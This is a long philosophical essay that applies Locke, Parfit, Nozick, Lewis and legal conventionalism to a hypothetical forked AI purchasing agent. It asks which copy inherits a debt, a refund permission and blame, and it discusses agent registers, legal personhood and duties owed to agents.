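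Argentina may test a version of the idea with a bill, which its government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues respond in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that registration and credentials that the authorities can revoke would keep such companies under control. But they criticise the bill for requiring neither a register of keys nor disclosure of the real owners. The bill would make an automated company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim might be unable to find out which company was responsible.

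## What theories of personal identity say each copy inherits

A court can order the wholesaler to repay a customer without deciding whether A or B is the agent that overcharged them. Theories of personal identity start with that question. Philosophers designed them for people, but each theory covers the case of one person with two successors, so an operator can apply them to the noon fork. The $800 promise, the approval for one $600 refund and the blame for the $300 overcharge are good test cases.

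A theory of identity specifies which later agent, if any, is the source agent. Working out who inherits the source's promises, permissions or blame takes another premise. The usual one, called the identity premise here, is that only the agent that made a promise owes it, only the agent that received a permission may use it, and only the agent that did wrong deserves the blame. Many of the strange results below come from combining this premise with a theory of identity, so someone who dislikes a result can reject either the premise or the theory.

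### Locke and the memory of past acts

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person's identity extends back as far as their consciousness of past actions (quoted in Perry 1972). According to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Locke also thought that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten. His theory therefore implies a conclusion about blame even without the premise about identity.

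If an agent's records count as its memory, A and B both remember the overcharge, so both did it and both are to blame. Thomas Reid objected in the following century that if consciousness could pass from one being to another, "two or twenty intelligent beings may be the same person". Perry uses tense to avoid the contradiction. In his example, Brown-Jones and Smith-Jones both seem to remember Jones's life. Perry wants to say that both did everything they seem to remember and that both *were* Jones. He can still say that they are two people now.

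On Perry's version, A and B both made the promise to the supplier. But there was only one act of promising, so it is natural to hold them jointly and severally liable for one debt of $800. Likewise, both copies received the approval, but the manager approved only one refund.

On Locke's view, an operator could change which agents are guilty by editing their memories. If the wholesaler removes the overcharge from B's notes, B becomes innocent while A stays guilty. If it removes the entry from A's notes too, nobody is guilty of the overcharge. Pasting the note into another company's agent would make that agent guilty. The philosopher Peter Geach called Locke's view of forgotten crimes "morally repugnant", and Parfit agrees that memory loss alone doesn't seem enough to remove blame.

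A follower of Locke can reply that direct memory is only one of the links between an agent and its past. B's plans, habits and other notes still continue from the source agent's, so B stays connected to that agent after one entry is deleted. The unrelated agent has the note but none of the other links. Counting these other links turns Locke's theory into a theory of psychological continuity.

### A debtor that escapes by forking

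Parfit gives the name R to the relation that holds when a later person's memories, intentions and character come from an earlier person's in the right way. R can hold between one person and two successors, but identity can't. To define identity, he therefore adds uniqueness, U, which means that R holds with only one later person:

personal identity = R + U.

At noon R holds between the source agent and both A and B, so uniqueness fails. The theory alone implies that neither copy is the source agent. If we add the identity premise, nobody owes the supplier $800, nobody may use the refund approval and nobody is to blame for the overcharge. Forking could also wipe out the debt by accident. Suppose an employee secretly copied the agent to another server at 11:00 and ran it there for a minute. Then the source agent would have ended at 11:00, and the supplier would have lost its claim because of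 a program that only the employee knew about. Deleting the secret copy wouldn't restore the claim, because for that minute there were two successors.

The best defence of the theory is to give up the premise that identity is what matters. Parfit accepts that neither successor is the original person, but denies that this matters much.

### Parfit on what a division preserves

Parfit's argument about the divided brain has five steps:

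1. A person would survive if surgeons moved their whole brain into another body.
2. People can survive with half of their brain destroyed.
3. So a person would survive if surgeons destroyed one half of the brain and moved the other.
4. In a division, the person has this same relation to each successor. The only difference is that the other half survives too.
5. The other half's survival changes nothing in the relation to either successor, so the relation still contains what matters in ordinary survival.

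Parfit writes that someone who regards division as death confuses two with zero. He compares them to a person who learns that a drug could double their years of life and thinks that taking it would kill them. The only difference in division is that the extra years happen at the same time. He accepts that having two successors instead of one can make a small difference. For example, if he most wanted to write a certain book, both successors would want to write it, but it would be pointless for both to do so.

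This argument is about what a person facing division has reason to care about. It shows that A and B inherit the $800 debt only if the relation that gives someone reason to care about a successor also passes on their obligations. Ordinary debts count against that premise. R isn't necessary for owing money, because a dead person's estate owes their debts even though it has no memories. Nor is R sufficient, because if the supplier waives the debt, the agent owes nothing, even with its memory intact.

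Uniqueness also matters much more to a creditor than to the person who divides. Each copy can have the whole of R, but the supplier should get $800 only once. R does not determine whether the copies owe $800 together or $800 each.

Parfit notices a similar problem when he imagines being torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire. Before dividing, he could plan for one successor to do the duty and the other to follow the desire. Both would inherit the plan, but the one assigned the duty would feel the same temptation and could ask why he should be the one to do it. The source agent could likewise write "copy A pays the supplier" just before noon. Both copies would inherit the note, but A would have more reason than B to pay only because of the wholesaler's instruction, not because of R.

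### Parfit on punishment and promises

Parfit treats desert and commitments as separate questions from survival. He calls the successors Lefty and Righty and asks whether Lefty deserves punishment for crimes committed before the division. People who believe that identity is a deep further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, could hold that the original person is Righty and that Lefty is innocent because he didn't exist at the time. They should still admit that if the crimes showed the original to be a homicidal maniac, Lefty is one too, which might justify detaining him before he harms anyone. Similarly, the wholesaler has to correct B's faulty delivery note to prevent harm, whether or not B deserves blame.

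Parfit himself rejects the deep further fact. He thinks this leaves two defensible positions. Either nobody ever deserves punishment for a past crime, or psychological continuity is enough for desert. On the second position, both copies deserve blame for the overcharge. Parfit knows of no argument for choosing one over the other, and he compares the disagreement to the dispute over whether people can deserve punishment if earlier causes made their actions inevitable.

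Parfit also argues that a person deserves less blame for a past act as their psychological connections to their earlier self weaken. His example is a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit treats the old man somewhat like an accomplice of the young one, since accomplices can be more or less guilty. On this view, a full copy made at noon would deserve as much blame as the source agent, and a copy that started from a short summary might deserve less.

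He makes parallel claims about promises. He thinks the view that past promises never bind us can be defended, and so can its denial. He also finds it plausible that a promise binds less when the connections are weaker. This last claim would be hard to apply to money. For example, a supplier owed $800 would not accept $700 just because the buyer's agent had condensed its memory.

Parfit suggests that someone could promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", so that the promise still holds however the recipient changes. It is less clear that the person making a promise can bind their own later selves, because plausibly people can commit only themselves. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler can bind itself, but it isn't clear that the source agent can bind A and B by promising on their behalf.

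Changes in the recipient also affect who can release the promisor. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who arranges to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to block any later attempt to revoke the gift, even if he asks her to allow it. In middle age, he asks. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that his later self can't release her from it. On this view, if a supplier's agent had changed as much, its waiver of the $800 might not be valid. In practice, however much the agent has changed, the wholesaler should ask whether the supplier has authorised it to waive debts.

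### Nozick and the rival copy

Robert Nozick's *Personal Identity through Time* (1981), excerpted in the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), proposes that being the same thing as something earlier means being its closest continuer. A continuer must develop causally out of the earlier thing, so a chance lookalike doesn't count. It must also be close enough, and closer than any rival, so if two continuers tie, neither is the original.

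The theory doesn't specify which features make a continuer close. If only records count, A and B tie, so neither is the source agent, and under the identity premise the debt disappears, as it did under the uniqueness rule. Suppose the running process counts too, and A continues in the old process while B starts in a new one. Then A is the source agent, so it owes the $800, holds the refund approval and takes the blame, while B inherits nothing. But if A had crashed at noon, B would have been the closest continuer and would have inherited all three. B's memory and behavior would be the same in both cases, but its duties would depend on whether A had crashed.

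How long A runs also matters. Nozick considers a dying person whose half-brain continues in a new body while the old body stays alive for a time. He thinks the person can survive in the new body if the old one lasts another minute, but dies with the old one if it lasts three years. So B might inherit the debt if A crashed at 12:01 but not if A crashed a week later. The theory gives no cut-off for software.

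The overlap also creates a loophole. If the original person ends up in the new body only once the old body dies, whoever was in the new body before that was somebody else. That earlier person could commit a crime during the overlap and expect the later person to escape punishment, because the later person didn't exist yet. Nozick thinks we may surely punish the later person, but acknowledges "a morass of difficulties" for any view that leaves the overlap out of the person's life.

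Restoring an agent from a checkpoint also raises the question of whether it made the promises that came after that checkpoint. Suppose the runtime saves the agent at 10:00, the agent promises the $800 at 10:42 and crashes at 11:30, and the runtime restarts it from the saved state. Nozick lists several ways to trace a thing whose path comes to an end. On one, its identity jumps from the crash to whatever continues the nearest earlier state, so the restarted agent made the promise, though it has no record of doing so. On another, the restarted agent's history runs directly from the 10:00 state to the restart and never included the run that made the promise.

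Nozick has a good reply to the complaint about rivals. He says we may have to decide which of two ships is the original when it isn't clear, and that we resist doing so only for persons, especially ourselves. An operator can therefore decide in advance that the copy that keeps the old identifier is the closest. It also isn't very strange for B's duty to depend on A, since the wholesaler's backup rule requires B to pay if A stops. But under that rule the wholesaler owes the money throughout, and a tie between the copies can't cancel the debt.

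### Lewis and the two agents that promised

David Lewis held that when a person divides, the two resulting people existed all along and shared the part of their lives before the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, A and B both existed when the source agent made its promise, and they shared the stage (Lewis's term for a short segment of a person's life) that made it. The theory therefore implies that both promised the $800, both received the refund approval and both overcharged the customer, but it doesn't settle whether both must now pay.

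Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considers two people who share a stage before a division. One dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. They share every thought while they share a stage, so the one who will die soon can't wish for his own survival in particular. If they expect the division, their wish must be either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). If they don't expect it, they may think "let me survive", but this assumes there is only one of them, so "me" can't refer to either. Lewis concludes that they must also have the weak wish, even if they never think of it.

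The promise "I will pay you $800" has the same problem, because "I" can't refer to A rather than B. On the weak reading, at least one of them will pay. On the strong reading, each will pay, and the supplier gets $1,600. The weak reading fits a payment, but a promise of secrecy has to bind both copies. Lewis wrote about survival, not contracts, and his theory can't be used to choose between the readings, so the wholesaler and the supplier have to work out what the promise was for.

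Lewis's view also makes the number of agents in the past depend on the future. If the wholesaler runs a hundred copies next week, a hundred agents made this morning's promise, but fewer did if it cancels the plan. The supplier wouldn't know until the last fork how many agents had promised to pay it. Lewis's defenders could reply that the supplier doesn't need to know, because the agents all shared one act of promising and, on the weak reading, one payment keeps the promise.

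Parfit objected that if the first person dies early, the one who survives is the wrong person. The same objection applies if A stops before Friday and B pays, since A paid nothing. Lewis would presumably answer that A could never have made a promise about A alone, so B's payment keeps the only promise A made.

### Physical views and the agent's hardware

Physical theories hold that a person continues only if enough of their body or brain does. Bernard Williams used a case, retold by Nozick, to argue that people can't survive a jump from one place to another. Someone enters a machine and disappears, and two identical people appear, one of them ten feet to the left and the other ten feet to the right. Neither is the original person. Williams concludes that if only the left-hand one had appeared, he wouldn't have been the original either, because the mere possibility of a double rules it out.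 On his view, unlike Nozick's, whether someone is the original doesn't depend on whether a rival actually exists.

It isn't obvious what an agent's body would be. If it is the running process, the copy that stays in the old process is the source agent and, given the identity premise, it alone inherits the debt, the approval and the blame. That rule gives a clear answer, but every restart would cancel the agent's debts because it starts a new process. Zhao and Zhao's agent, which moved from Codex to Claude Code with its records intact, would count as a new agent that owed nothing.

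If the body is the model's weights, the debt survives a restart, but A and B share those weights with thousands of unrelated agents. The same entity would then have made promises for the wholesaler, the supplier and their competitors. Both the approval and the blame would belong to all of those agents.

A defender could treat a planned move to a new server as a repair, like replacing a ship's planks one at a time. Reid allowed that a ship can change completely and still count as the same ship if the change is gradual. But in the passage Parfit quotes, Reid added that we call this identity only for convenience, and that questions about it are often about words. He thought only personal identity could be "the foundation of all rights and obligations". If Reid is right, tracing the hardware can at most show the wholesaler which copy to call the source agent.

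### The verdicts compared with the working rules

The second column of the table gives what each theory implies by itself. The other columns add the identity premise, except where noted.

| Theory | The theory alone | $800 promise | $600 approval | Blame for the $300 overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke, with Perry's use of tense | Both copies did what they remember | Both owe it, if one act makes one debt | Both hold it, if one decision allows one refund | Both, without the premise |
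| Continuity with uniqueness | Neither copy is the source | Nobody owes it | Nobody may use it | Nobody |
| Parfit on what matters | Each copy has the relation that matters | Both, if R passes on duties, but the total is unsettled | Unsettled | Both or neither, without the premise |
| Nozick, if A is closer | A is the source | A owes it | A may use it | A |
| Nozick, if they tie | Neither copy is the source | Nobody owes it | Nobody may use it | Nobody |
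| Lewis | Both existed before noon and shared its acts | Both promised, but the total is unsettled | Both received it, but the number of refunds is unsettled | Both |
| Physical, by process | The copy in the old process is the source | That copy owes it | That copy may use it | That copy |
| Physical, by weights | Every agent on the model is one entity | All of them owe it | All of them may use it | All of them |
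| Working rules | No claim about identity | The wholesaler owes it, and A pays with B as backup | One use, recorded outside both copies | The wholesaler repays the customer and corrects every copy with the fault |

No theory makes the wholesaler the debtor, because none of them includes a principal. Perry's version of Locke comes closest on the promise, because it produces one debt that either copy can pay. The process view comes closest on the approval, and matches what *Agent libOS* does when the source agent keeps running. But under both views, the wholesaler could leave the faulty note in some of its agents. Locke would excuse a copy that had lost its record of the overcharge, even if it still had the wrong delivery price, and the process view would excuse B.

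The answer "nobody" follows from the theories that give it only if the identity premise is added. Without that premise, the uniqueness rule implies only that neither copy is the source agent, and contract law has to settle the question of the $800. The answer in Lewis's row is "both" because his theory implies that both agents made the promise, so anyone who denies that B promised anything has to reject the theory itself.

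### What language models say about their own identity

If an operator asked the copies which of them is the source agent, experiments suggest that the answer would depend heavily on what the operator had told them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models questions that named the wrong model family, expecting a model aware of its identity to correct them. Some models, including Google's gemini-2.0-flash, gave confused answers. The models were most confused about whether they were Claude.

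In other studies for the same paper, the researchers assigned identities in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. One prompt told the model that it was Gemini, built by Google. Models given a false identity typically favoured it more strongly when that identity was Claude. The researchers suggest that the models may simply have been easier to convince they were Claude. Whatever the reason, a sentence in the prompt could change which model the system favoured as itself.

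*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports a test of which identities models prefer. The models rated descriptions that identified them with their weights, their character or a collective, and some descriptions were deliberately incoherent. They generally preferred the coherent descriptions, even though they never saw a coherent and an incoherent version of the same identity together. But an incoherent character identity outscored the coherent collective one on every measure, apparently because the models' preference for being a character outweighed the incoherence.

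These ratings show which descriptions a model favours under particular instructions. They don't show that the descriptions are true, and they can't be used to choose between two copies with the same history. Nozick makes the same point about a person's duplicate, who also seems to himself to be the original. If the wholesaler's runtime told both copies at noon that they were buyer-17, both would probably say they were.

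The reports may still help predict behaviour. An agent that sees itself as the character it shares with its sibling might treat the sibling's promises as its own, while one that sees itself as a single conversation might ignore them. To test this, an operator would have to fork an agent that owes a test payment, vary what each copy reads about its identity, and count how many copies pay.

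## Should inheritance rules follow identity or convention?

The working rules for the purchasing agent assign the debt, the refund approval and the cost of the overcharge without settling which copy is the source agent. Some philosophers would object that this skips the most important question. There are three main positions. The first is the identity premise, that only the one who made a promise or did wrong can owe or deserve anything for it. The second is that people should choose inheritance rules based on their effects. The third is that promises, permissions and blame depend on different relations to the past, so a copy could inherit one without the others.

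### The case for putting identity first

Nobody should go to prison for someone else's crime. The identity premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* states for responsibility, captures this conviction. Punishing an innocent twin would be unjust even if it deterred as many crimes as punishing the guilty one, and the obvious explanation is that the innocent twin didn't do it. Someone who judges rules only by their effects has trouble giving that explanation.

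Promises seem to work similarly. If B is a different agent from the one that promised the $800, asking B to pay is like asking a bystander to pay. *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (Gurba 2023) argues more generally that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

A defender of this position can avoid concluding that forking cancels the debt by treating the wholesaler as the promisor, as contract law does. That reply works only if the agent has a principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If that agent made a promise and then forked, the defender would have to say whether either copy was the promisor, and on several theories neither is.

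### Rules chosen for their effects

Leibo and colleagues think the question of what a person really is has no useful answer. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something in order to solve a problem. These can be assigned separately, just as someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. A law could therefore hold an AI agent responsible for damage without giving it a vote. Whatever holds the bundle needs an "address", a stable way for others to find it, communicate with it and penalise it.

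Precedents for deciding legal status by convention include ships and a river. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor and the government wanted to reconcile two legal traditions. Neither law depends on a belief that the ship or the river is conscious.

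Copying is a particular problem for this approach. People can't easily change their bodies or their relationships to escape a penalty, but an agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which someone sets up to leave an old company's debts behind. They want a register that distinguishes new agents from continuations of old ones, and they describe two designs:

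| | Individualist register | Relational register |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies an agent | A permanent identifier of its own | Its supervisor, organisation, peers and lineage |
| When an agent counts as new | It starts from default settings, with no transferred state and with its own keys | It may need a new lineage, supervisor and organisation, and acceptance by its peers |
| Who bears a penalty | The agent that did wrong, and its operator if someone can find one | Mainly that agent, but also supervisors and peers that failed in their duties |

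An individualist register would count both A and B as continuations because both carry the noon state. Suppose the register bans B for fraud at 3:00 and B forks five minutes later. Neither of B's copies should get a clean record under either design. The designs differ over A, which separated from B before the fraud. An individualist register would not penalize A, while a relational one could put A on probation if A had a duty to monitor B. Neither design has been built, so nobody knows how well either would catch a copy that hides its origin.

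In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021), the legal scholar Antonia Waltermann also argues that the law doesn't have to wait for a theory of agency. She points out that medieval courts held animals criminally responsible, which shows that lawmakers can assign responsibility however they like. She adds that people's sense of their own agency is unreliable. In one experiment she cites, researchers used magnetic brain stimulation to make people move a finger, and the people believed they had chosen which one. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about who "really" acts, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone deserves punishment for a fraud they spent months planning.

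### Conventional persons and conventional debts

The claim that inheritance rules are conventions is easy to confuse with the claim that identity itself is a convention. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004) defend the claim about identity in *How to Be a Conventional Person*, where they hold that conventions partly constitute persons, so a person exists only if the relevant conventions do. According to *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*, such views share the idea that what it takes to remain the same person would have been different if our practices had been different.

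Someone can accept either claim without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Debts follow identity | Debts follow a rule chosen for its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity doesn't depend on our practices | A owes the $800 only if A really is the source agent | The fork plan decides who pays, even if A really is the source agent |
| Identity depends on our practices | A owes the $800 only if accepted practice counts A as the source agent | The fork plan decides who pays, whatever practice counts as the same agent |

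In *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, the philosopher Trenton Merricks objects to the claim that identity depends on convention, asking "who among us honestly fears death by paradigm shift?" It is hard to believe that someone could stop existing because other people changed their concepts. But the objection doesn't apply to conventional debts, since a legislature can clearly end a debt by shortening the time limit for claims.

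Creditors face the most risk when identity depends on practice and debts follow identity, because whoever controls the practice can then cancel debts. Merricks quotes Nozick's view that people's identity depends partly on how they conceive of themselves. If the same were true of agents, the wholesaler could tell both copies in their prompts that they were new agents, and the supplier would lose its $800.

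Inheritance rules may be conventions, but the choice between them matters more than the choice between driving on the left or the right. The supplier cares a great deal whether the debt it is owed passes to a copy with money. Leibo and colleagues make the same point about norms in general, that people may strongly prefer one norm even though they could have adopted another.

### A different relation for each concern

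The third position comes from the philosopher David Shoemaker (not the Sydney Shoemaker who introduced quasi-memory). Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, argued that responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future may each relate to identity in a different way. He later went further. Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, argues that these concerns depend on ownership, meaning whether an act or a burden is *yours*, and that ownership is not the same as identity. He has three main examples for responsibility:

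- If someone does something and then divides, the act can belong to both successors, although neither is identical to the original person.
- If five people rob a bank together, the robbery belongs fully to each of them, although none of them is identical to the group.
- If a parent orders their children to smash a neighbour's valuables, the parent owns those acts without having performed them.

Like the wholesaler, the parent answers for acts its agents carry out. The robbery example suggests how A and B could both be fully to blame for one $300 overcharge. Shoemaker says that full responsibility isn't summed across people, so five robbers don't produce five times as much of it. But each robber decided separately to take part, whereas A and B inherited a single decision. The example therefore shows that several people can be fully responsible for one act, but not that copying a decision also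 copies the responsibility for it.

Ownership also depends on different things in different cases. Shoemaker thinks an act remains someone's own if they keep the values and concerns that led to it, even if they have lost most of their other mental traits. Compensation can depend on the body instead. Suppose someone breaks Johann's wrist, and Johann then undergoes such a complete mental change that he calls himself Sebastian. Healing the wrist still makes up for the injury, because it is the same wrist. *The practical importance of personal identity* argues that we are normally responsible only for ourselves because we are normally the only ones we directly control.

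On this view, B could have the faulty delivery note that caused the overcharge but no permission to refund it and no duty to pay the $800. These are consistent because each depends on a different relation.

Marya Schechtman, another philosopher, thinks this splits people up too much. She argues that our concerns centre on a single individual who lives a "person-life", the kind of life that people typically live in a human culture. Shoemaker and Tobia's survey *Personal Identity* quotes her on the child she feeds, scolds and teaches: "I have a single son who has all of these aspects". Shoemaker replies that her answer is true but uninformative, like saying "because he's a dog" each time a child asks why the dog barks at the doorbell, sniffs the ground or eats special food.

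Schechtman's point has a practical parallel in the wholesaler's business. A supplier doesn't want to deal with one agent that owes the money, another that has it and a third that can explain the delay. The supplier could instead deal with the named contact, an idea borrowed from Delaware's division law, while the wholesaler records debts, permissions and faults separately.

### Four demands on any rule

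A good inheritance rule should meet four requirements, whether it follows identity or convention. It must not let forking cancel a debt or multiply a power. It must leave someone able to do what the source agent promised, and it must respect those who relied on the promise.

| Demand | A convention that meets it | What someone must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cancel a debt | The debt lasts until someone pays it or the creditor releases the debtor | Payments and the creditor's messages |
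| Don't multiply a power | All copies draw on one recorded limit | Which agents descend from the source agent |
| Leave someone able to perform | Whoever gets the task also gets the money and permission for it | Budgets and credentials |
| Respect those who relied on the promise | The fork leaves the creditor no worse off | What the creditor was relying on |

None of these conventions requires a theory of identity. The second depends on descent, but the lineage record shows that B came from the source agent whether or not B *is* the source agent.

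The demand about powers also shows where Shoemaker's position needs an extra rule. Two copies can both own a past mistake without harm, but if both own the refund approval, the wholesaler may pay twice. A pluralist can accept this and say that permissions, unlike blame, need a limit on their total use.

Identity is little help with the third demand. Even if A were certainly the agent that promised the $800, that wouldn't give it the money to pay. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. An AI agent could similarly be required to hold registered capital or insurance.

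A fork could defeat such a scheme unless claims still applied to the agent's money after it was divided between the copies. Suppose an agent with no owner has a fund of $5,000, causes $4,000 of damage, and then forks into two copies with $2,500 each. The victim recovers only $2,500 if just one copy has to answer for the damage, but the full $4,000 if they can claim against both funds.

The fourth demand is the hardest to meet, because creditors rely on different things. A supplier waiting for $800 doesn't care who sends it. But a customer might have hired the source agent to negotiate a lease because it had spent three months learning about the customer's business. A full copy could replace that agent, but a copy that started from a one-page summary would be a poor substitute. The customer's claim therefore depends on how much knowledge a copy has kept. Both A and B could have kept enough,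 so the claim depends on memory rather than identity.

Convention can meet this demand, but choosing a convention for its overall effects doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose that dropping small debts at every fork saved operators $50 in record-keeping and cost suppliers $40. The total effect would be positive, but suppliers would still have a legitimate complaint. To reject this convention, a conventionalist has to add that people who rely on promises have claims of their own. That moral premise about promises doesn't depend on who is identical to whom.

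### Penalties for a copy that may have interests

Suppose the wholesaler discovers B's fraud and deletes A as well, to be safe. If agents are only tools, the wholesaler has lost a working tool. But if A has interests that matter morally, the wholesaler has destroyed an innocent party, and the benefit to customers may not justify that.

Leibo and colleagues would avoid the question of what A feels. They note that American soldiers risked their lives to protect bomb-disposal robots they knew could not suffer, and they expect people to quarrel over how to treat AI agents. They suggest that policy should aim to reduce these quarrels rather than respond to the supposed feelings of machines. This approach could work for an agent with human defenders, but it would not protect a copy that ran unnoticed on a server for ten minutes, however much it could suffer.

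A better reply is to separate the practical arguments from the moral ones. Arbel and colleagues defend penalties for AI agents on purely practical grounds, but add that if AI systems had morally relevant mental lives, that would be a further reason to treat them as legal persons. Similarly, the wholesaler could use a convention to decide who pays and a separate moral limit to decide what it may do to a copy. Pausing A while someone checks its notes would protect customers without treating A as guilty, but deleting A would need a stronger reason.

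Wrongs committed before the fork are harder to handle. If A and B are both responsible for the source agent's fraud and both can suffer, each might deserve the full penalty. With a hundred copies, one fraud would lead to a hundred full penalties. A convention could cap the total, but it couldn't establish whether the second copy deserved any punishment. The identity-first position is most persuasive here, although it still needs a theory that gives a believable answer when one agent becomes two.

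### Rules that the stronger party imposes

A large buyer could put a clause in its contracts under which all small debts lapse whenever it forks an agent. Suppliers who need the business would sign, and the clause would become a working but unfair convention.

Some historical examples are much worse. Married women in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent until 1957, as Waltermann notes, and Roman law gave slaves whatever legal position suited their owners. She uses such cases to show what the law can do, and insists that a separate argument is needed for what it should do.

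Leibo and colleagues accept that power will influence who gets which rights, and that their approach doesn't resolve struggles over them. They think people can still criticise a norm for its consequences or its supporters' reasons, or by appealing to other norms. For example, a supplier could object that the lapse clause conflicts with the rule that buyers pay for what they receive, a rule the large buyer relies on when it sells its own goods.

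This reply works less well for people whom all the accepted norms exclude. Leibo and colleagues also hold that a theory is untenable if it declares most people irrational or immoral. In a society where most people supported slavery, that principle would have counted against the abolitionists' theory. A conventionalist can drop the principle and keep the rest. For forks, a conventionalist can also require that a rule be acceptable to someone who doesn't know whether they will be the debtor or the creditor. The lapse clause would fail that test, but the test is a standard of fairness that no convention has to include.

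### When the parties have different conventions

Suppose the wholesaler holds only A responsible for the $800, while the supplier's trade association holds every copy liable for the source agent's debts. At noon the wholesaler transfers B to a retailer. When the $800 doesn't arrive on Friday, the supplier bills the retailer for a debt the retailer has never heard of, although each company has followed its own convention.

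Leibo and colleagues welcome a variety of overlapping authorities, each able to give agents a different bundle of rights and duties, because it allows experiments and compromise. That variety also makes disputes like this one more likely. Theories of identity don't offer a neutral way to settle them, because the theories disagree with one another at least as much as the two companies do.

The parties can avoid the dispute by specifying in the contract which fork rules apply. If they haven't, a sensible default is to use whichever rule better protects the party that didn't fork, but only against the party that did. The wholesaler chose to fork its agent and could have warned the supplier, so it should bear the cost of the confusion. The supplier could then collect from the wholesaler, and the retailer would owe nothing unless it had agreed to take on the debt.

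### If people owed something to the agents themselves

The claims considered so far all belong to the supplier, the customers and the wholesaler. If people also owed something to agents in their own right, the $800 would still be due, but several of the working rules would need to change.

The wholesaler could no longer delete a copy just because the afternoon's work was over. Leibo and colleagues distinguish an owner, who may usually destroy what they own, from a guardian, who must act for a ward's benefit. An operator with duties to its agents would be closer to a guardian. It would also have a conflict of interest at the 5:00 merge, because ending both copies would be convenient for it and possibly bad for A and B. Giving A a debt with no money to pay it would become unfair to A as well as to the supplier.

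Some claims would multiply at a fork. If the wholesaler owed the source agent $100 in wages, A and B could share the $100. But if it had a duty not to make the source agent suffer, it would have that duty in full towards each copy, because keeping A comfortable would not relieve B's pain. Claims to compensation could also multiply. If an attacker had damaged the source agent's memory at 11:00, each copy would need its own repair. An agent could then create new claims by copying itself. A society that wanted to prevent this without weakening the protection of existing copies would have to limit forking.

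The philosophical theories would also matter more than they do for money. Suppose A objects to its deletion at 5:00, and the wholesaler replies that A has lost nothing because B will continue. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, the reply has some merit, although B lacks A's memories of the afternoon. If survival requires identity, A ends when it is deleted. The wholesaler couldn't settle this by adopting a convention, because the convention would be fair to A only if it were right about what A stood to lose.
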